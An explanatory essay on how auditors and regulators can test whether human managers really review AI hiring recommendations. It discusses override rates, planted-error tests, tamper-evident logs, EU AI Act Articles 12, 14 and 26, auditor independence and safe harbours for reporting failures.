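Two very different employers can have the same rate. Ignoring wrongful overrides, the rate is the share of recommendations that are wrong multiplied by the share of those errors that reviewers catch:

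| | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 5% | 1% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 20% | 100% |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors left in 10,000 decisions | 400 | 0 |

Wrongful overrides make the override rate even less informative. A manager who reverses every hundredth recommendation without reading any of them also has a rate of 1%.

An override rate of zero over thousands of difficult cases is suspicious, and so is a sudden fall in the rate after the employer introduces a productivity target. But the auditor still has to find out why. In a 2025 draft, the Dutch data protection authority called the rate a "starting point for further investigation", according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*.

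### Reasons, and a judgment before the AI's answer

Many systems ask reviewers for a reason only when they disagree with the recommendation, which discourages disagreement. If a manager has 14.4 seconds per application and needs two minutes to explain an override, each override uses the time for about eight other applications. Asking for a reason either way removes much of that disincentive and gives the auditor a written explanation to examine when the manager agrees. The ICO expects organisations to record what reviewers considered when they made their final decision, and Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers write the justification in their own words.

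An auditor can compare reviewers' stated reasons for rejecting applicants with the applicants' files. "Not enough relevant experience" could apply to anyone, but "Has run a warehouse but never managed staff" suggests that somebody read the application, particularly if the software's summary left out those details. This evidence is weaker than it was a few years ago because a chatbot can now quickly write specific reasons for thousands of applicants.

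An employer could have the manager record her own answer before she sees the AI's recommendation, with the software storing both along with her final answer. Her judgment affects the result if she sometimes keeps her answer when the AI's recommendation differs and can explain why, but not if she switches every time.

This takes too long for 10,000 applications, but she could do it for a random 200. At five minutes each, that is about 17 hours. She must not know which files are in the sample until she opens them, or be able to look up the score elsewhere. She may also work more carefully on these 200 than on the rest, so they are better evidence of what she can do than of what she usually does.

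### Samples and interviews

An auditor who can't examine every case can draw a random sample. She should choose it herself, because the company would be tempted to offer its best files. Suppose she checks 60 rejections and finds that the manager opened every application before rejecting it. If the manager had left 5% of all rejected applications unopened, a sample of 60 would include at least one unopened one about 95% of the time. She can therefore be fairly sure that the manager opened most of the rejected applications.

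An auditor can check the quality of the decisions by giving a sample to independent reviewers who don't know what the AI recommended. In a sample of 400 decisions that the managers left unchanged, the reviewers should find about 16 errors at the first employer in the table and none at the second. This method uses real mistakes, but it depends on the reviewers' ability to recognize them. Two experienced recruiters may disagree about an applicant without either being wrong.

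Auditors can use interviews to interpret the numbers. A manager may mention that her supervisor questions every override, or that she stopped checking low scores last spring. Her account of a particular case is less reliable, because she may have forgotten it and be using the file to reconstruct a plausible reason. It helps to interview several managers separately and begin with ordinary questions, such as what they do when they have 500 applications left on a Friday afternoon.

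### Planted errors

A planted error is a wrong recommendation that someone inserts to see whether reviewers catch it. The auditor might write 30 applications from invented candidates who clearly meet the requirements, have the software give them low scores, and scatter them among the 10,000 real ones. She counts how many of these low scores the manager overrides, then withdraws the invented applications before they affect any real applicant's chances. Reviewing all 30 takes the manager about seven minutes at the manager's usual speed.

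A reviewer who catches 10% of errors will find about 3 of the 30, and one who catches 80% will find about 24. Chance will almost never hide a difference that large, but it could easily hide a smaller one. A reviewer who catches 70% would find about 21, only three fewer than one who catches 80%, and either count can vary by two or three by chance.

The auditor can also use the result to estimate how often the system is wrong, by dividing the override rate by the share of planted errors caught. This assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. With an override rate of 1%, if a manager catches 3 of the 30 planted errors, the system is wrong about 10% of the time, and she misses about 900 errors in 10,000 decisions. If she catches 24, the system is wrong 1.25% of the time, and she misses about 25.

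The auditor must count false alarms too, because a manager who reversed every recommendation would catch all 30 errors. *EduPanel* (2026) measured both in an experiment with an AI system that assesses teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of the false positives but only 40% of the false negatives, in which the AI had failed to flag something. They revised their own ratings after 21% of the wrong outputs and 17% of the correct ones, so an auditor who counted only revisions would have seen little sign that the experts could tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

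The accuracy of the estimate of missed errors depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and acknowledges that nobody knows how closely they resemble the errors in real papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An auditor who plants only glaring contradictions may therefore overestimate how well a hiring manager catches errors. The auditor should also plant some subtler errors, such as leaving an applicant's best qualification out of the software's summary.

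### Tests outside the laboratory

The Dutch authority's draft also recommended "mystery shopping", in which the organisation introduces misleading data or outputs to check whether its assessors notice. The authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The ICO, the British regulator, lists mystery shopping only as an option, but expects organisations to keep override logs, which are a weaker test.

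No regulator appears to have published an audit that used planted errors to test a claim of human review. In the closest official example, the New York State Comptroller made test calls to the city's hotline, but these tested the regulator, not an employer's managers.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses controlled studies with mostly artificial checking tasks. The experts in *EduPanel* knew that checking the AI was part of their task. A manager with 9,000 applications left to process would probably catch fewer errors than they did, but nobody seems to have measured this at a real employer.

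### What a tamper-evident log proves

All these measures rely on records that the employer keeps and could alter before the auditor arrives. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. It works like this:

1. The manager rejects application 17, and the software writes an entry with the time, her user name and the decision.
2. The software calculates a hash of the entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
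3. When she rejects application 18, the software includes the first entry's hash in the second entry. It then hashes the whole second entry, puts that hash in the third, and so on.
4. The auditor recalculates the hashes. If somebody has changed the first entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the second.

An employer could change the first entry and recalculate every hash after it. If the employer sends the latest hash to an outsider every evening, the outsider can detect this, because the rewritten log would end in a different hash from the one the outsider holds.

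The software may also act before it has safely stored the record, so a crash between the two steps can destroy the evidence. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that addresses this problem in software that decides whether to allow requests to an AI system. The prototype returns a digitally signed receipt stating whether it has safely stored the record. It later groups records into signed batches, so that anyone with a receipt can check that a batch contains the matching record.

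On Beshane's laptop-class processor, the prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second without waiting for storage and about 242 when it waited, with a typical delay of 16 milliseconds. That slowdown would be a serious problem for a busy AI service but wouldn't matter to a manager who makes one decision every 14.4 seconds. An employer could even send each rejected applicant a receipt, which would make it hard to rewrite the record of the review after the applicant complained.

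The receipt wouldn't prove that a review took place. Beshane's prototype does not verify the user's identity or the time that the calling software supplies, so if a colleague used the manager's login, the log would record the wrong name. The operator can also leave out records before sealing a batch, or show people different versions of the log, which could go unnoticed unless they compare them. Above all, a manager who clicks "reject" without reading still produces a valid entry. Recordings of the creative process have the same limit.

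### When a log can support a legal finding

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that ordinary logs lack information needed to answer yes-or-no questions about specific events. To answer such a question, an auditor needs a record that identifies the legal category of each event and the relationship between events on which the answer depends.

One of his examples is whether a human was able to intervene, which depends on whether somebody had the authority and enough time at the moment of decision. Suppose the log entry is "14:02:07, user 31, reject, permitted". An auditor could tell from it that the software allowed an action, but not that user 31 was a human reviewer who could have advanced the applicant, or when the rejection took effect. If the log also recorded her role, her powers that day and that the rejection email went out at 18:00, the auditor could conclude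 that she had almost four hours to change the decision.

Janssen's argument about what a record needs is convincing, but he stresses that meeting his criterion isn't sufficient. A company can label events falsely or leave some out, so better records provide "legibility, not truthfulness". He has planned an experiment in which three groups of experts answer the same questions from plain logs, logs that also show how data moved, and fully labelled records, but he hasn't reported any results. Even if experts answer best from the labelled records, those records will help an auditor more in judging whether the manager could intervene than in judging whether she thought about the application.

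An auditor can use a log of approvals to find out whom to interview, but not to establish that the reviewers exercised judgment, because an employer whose token reviewer approves everything would also have a complete log. Some companies still sell logging as if it were proof of oversight. *Traccia* (2026), which describes a platform for recording AI activity, presents a stored approval as putting the EU AI Act's oversight requirement into practice because it links the automated decision to the human who approved it.

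### Articles 12, 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act treats logging and oversight as separate duties, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out. It also divides them between a high-risk system's provider and its deployer, the organisation that uses it:

| Article | Who it mainly binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
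| 14 | Provider | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, including by overriding or stopping it |
| 26 | Deployer | The overseers have competence, training, authority and support, and the deployer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed all three. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's main high-risk list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030. Many private employers may therefore not have to comply immediately, but hiring software changes often, so few tools are likely to stay exempt for long.

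None of the three articles explicitly requires proof that the overseer catches errors. Article 14 covers what the system enables her to do, and the European Commission's *Article 26* covers who she is and what support she has. An employer could argue that it complies even if a trained manager with a working override button approves everything. An authority could reply that Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively", and that someone with 14.4 seconds per application lacks the necessary support. If the manager missed errors planted by an auditor, that would be good evidence for the authority's reply.

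The logs may not help an auditor much. Article 12 requires a record of who verified the results only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. A hiring tool's log might record every score without naming the manager who checked it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and times are not enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from how people share tasks and exercise oversight. Because the minimum retention period is only six months, an auditor who visits once a year might also find that the employer has lawfully deleted half the year's logs.

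### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseer has been trained and warned about trusting the system too much, and whether there is a stop button. An empirical test would have her monitor the system for a set period and measure whether she detects bad outputs and overrides them correctly.

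Checklists are inexpensive and help an honest company notice what it has forgotten. In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor published one that EU institutions can use to assess themselves. EDPS (2026) also advises stricter oversight where the risks are higher. According to DLA Piper, the checklist covers logs, performance indicators, analysis of what caused a failure, and operators' authority to disregard the system. But an employer can complete such a checklist without knowing whether its managers catch any of the system's errors.

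Langer and colleagues object that empirical tests need expertise and money, may not carry over from one workplace to another, and may need repeating after a software update or a change of staff. These are serious problems for testing a system that monitors a power station, but less so for hiring, where an experienced recruiter could probably write 30 invented applications in a week. They also note that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so an auditor can't always say which recommendation is wrong. She can avoid this by planting only clear mistakes, such as a score based on somebody else's CV, but then she doesn't learn whether the manager notices unfairness.

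One proposal is to combine the methods, for instance by running a planted-error experiment when the checklist gives unclear results. That could miss the most dangerous companies, because an employer with a sham review can have a good lawyer prepare clear answers to the checklist. It would be better to choose some employers at random for planted-error tests and others because of their caseloads. A regulator would test an employer whose caseload leaves 14.4 seconds per application before one whose caseload leaves five minutes.

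### Who audits and who pays

If the employer chooses and pays the auditor, she may lose next year's contract for reporting that managers caught only 3 of 30 errors. New York City's bias audits have this weakness because employers hire their own auditors. Barring the auditor from other business with the employer helps a little, but she still depends on the audit fee.

The regulator could choose the auditor and have the employer pay a fixed price. The European Union adopted something similar for certain high-risk systems that need an outside assessment before sale and for which the European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules. The Commission assigns the assessment to an approved assessor, which acts on its behalf, and the provider pays the assessor directly. The Commission can take the work away if the assessor does it badly, so the assessor has more reason to satisfy the Commission than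 to satisfy the provider.

The AI Office can also appoint independent auditors to monitor the systems it supervises. It supervises only systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large platforms or search engines. An employer that buys a hiring tool from another company answers to its national authority instead. An assessment before sale couldn't test the employer's managers, because they wouldn't have started using the tool yet.

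An employer's auditor has a conflict of interest because it wants to avoid finding a failure. Regulators could avoid this by running the tests themselves, but their staff is limited. They could also let trade unions or applicants' groups send in invented applications. These groups don't depend on the employer, but they can't control the software's scores, and they may have just as strong a motive to find a failure.

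### Monitoring the people who review

A log of which files a manager opened and for how long can give an auditor evidence of oversight, but it would also let her employer monitor her work minute by minute. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose logs identified the customer organisation that used its AI but not the individual overseer. Identifying individual users would have required changes to the login and logging systems and might have conflicted with data privacy.

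An auditor often doesn't need managers' names. If a team of ten catches 12% of the planted errors, the employer has a problem regardless of who missed the rest. The employer could replace names with codes, let only the auditor match the codes to names, and delete the detailed records after the audit. It should also tell managers that tests happen, though not when. Some will check more carefully as a result, as the employer says it wants them to.

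Naming individuals would also make it easy to blame them for decisions that their employer made. A manager with 14.4 seconds per application will fail almost any test. The auditor can check whether her workload is the cause by repeating the test with five minutes per application. If she then catches 24 errors instead of 3, she is competent but had too little time. The ICO expects organisations to give human reviewers a manageable caseload, so the failure would be the employer's.

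### Reviewers who learn the test

Managers will adapt to whatever an auditor checks. If she checks how long they spend on each file, they can leave files open. If she counts overrides, they can reverse a few borderline decisions every week, which may harm applicants whom the software had assessed correctly. If she reads their reasons, they can paste in text from a chatbot.

A test that uses planted errors is harder to pass without reviewing the applications, but managers may learn to recognise the planted cases. For example, invented applicants might all have joined on the same day or have no online presence. An auditor can reduce this risk by using real past applicants, disguising their details and altering their scores, and by changing the type of error each time.

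A manager could also give every application to a second AI model and copy its objections. Since the best system in Litvak's test caught 71 of 100 planted errors, she might catch many of the auditor's planted errors without reading anything. Applicants might be better off with two models than with one model and a tired manager, but the decision would still have no meaningful human involvement, and the employer's report would be false. The auditor would need to combine planted errors with other evidence, for example by asking the manager the next day why she had advanced a particular applicant.

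Combining measures helps because it is hard to fake them all at once. A manager who leaves files open to appear thorough will still miss planted errors. One who relies on a second model may give excellent written reasons but be unable to explain them in an interview. No single result should decide the matter, particularly because an honest manager can perform poorly one week.

### Safe harbours for candid reports

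An employer that tests its own managers may create evidence against itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator inspects 10% of employers, that an inspection has a 20% chance of exposing a sham review, and that exposure would cost the employer £500,000. The expected loss is £10,000. The employer then tests its managers by planting 30 errors, and they catch 3. If inspectors can demand the results, any inspection will expose the earlier failure, and the expected loss rises to £50,000. A cautious lawyer might advise against the test.

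A safe harbour would protect an employer from some penalties if it reported the failure and corrected it. If testing, reporting and offering new reviews to recent applicants cost £8,000 in total and led to no fine, the employer would be better off knowing the truth than avoiding it. The British regulator did something similar informally when it wrote to 16 organisations about their hiring instead of fining them, but an employer can't count on the same treatment.

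Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 rewards candour once the AI Office has started investigating, but gives an employer no particular reason to come forward before that. During an investigation, a company can offer commitments to comply, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. The Office can reopen the case if the company broke its commitments or supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, and it can fine companies that give misleading answers to its requests.

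A safe harbour could also reward employers that knowingly run a sham for years and confess when an inspection seems likely. To prevent this, regulators could require employers to report before any notice of inspection, refuse protection for a second report of the same failure, and leave applicants free to claim compensation. They could also recover whatever the employer saved by not reviewing the applications, so that an employer that had lied would gain nothing by confessing late. An employer that had made an honest mistake would repay the savings without a fine.
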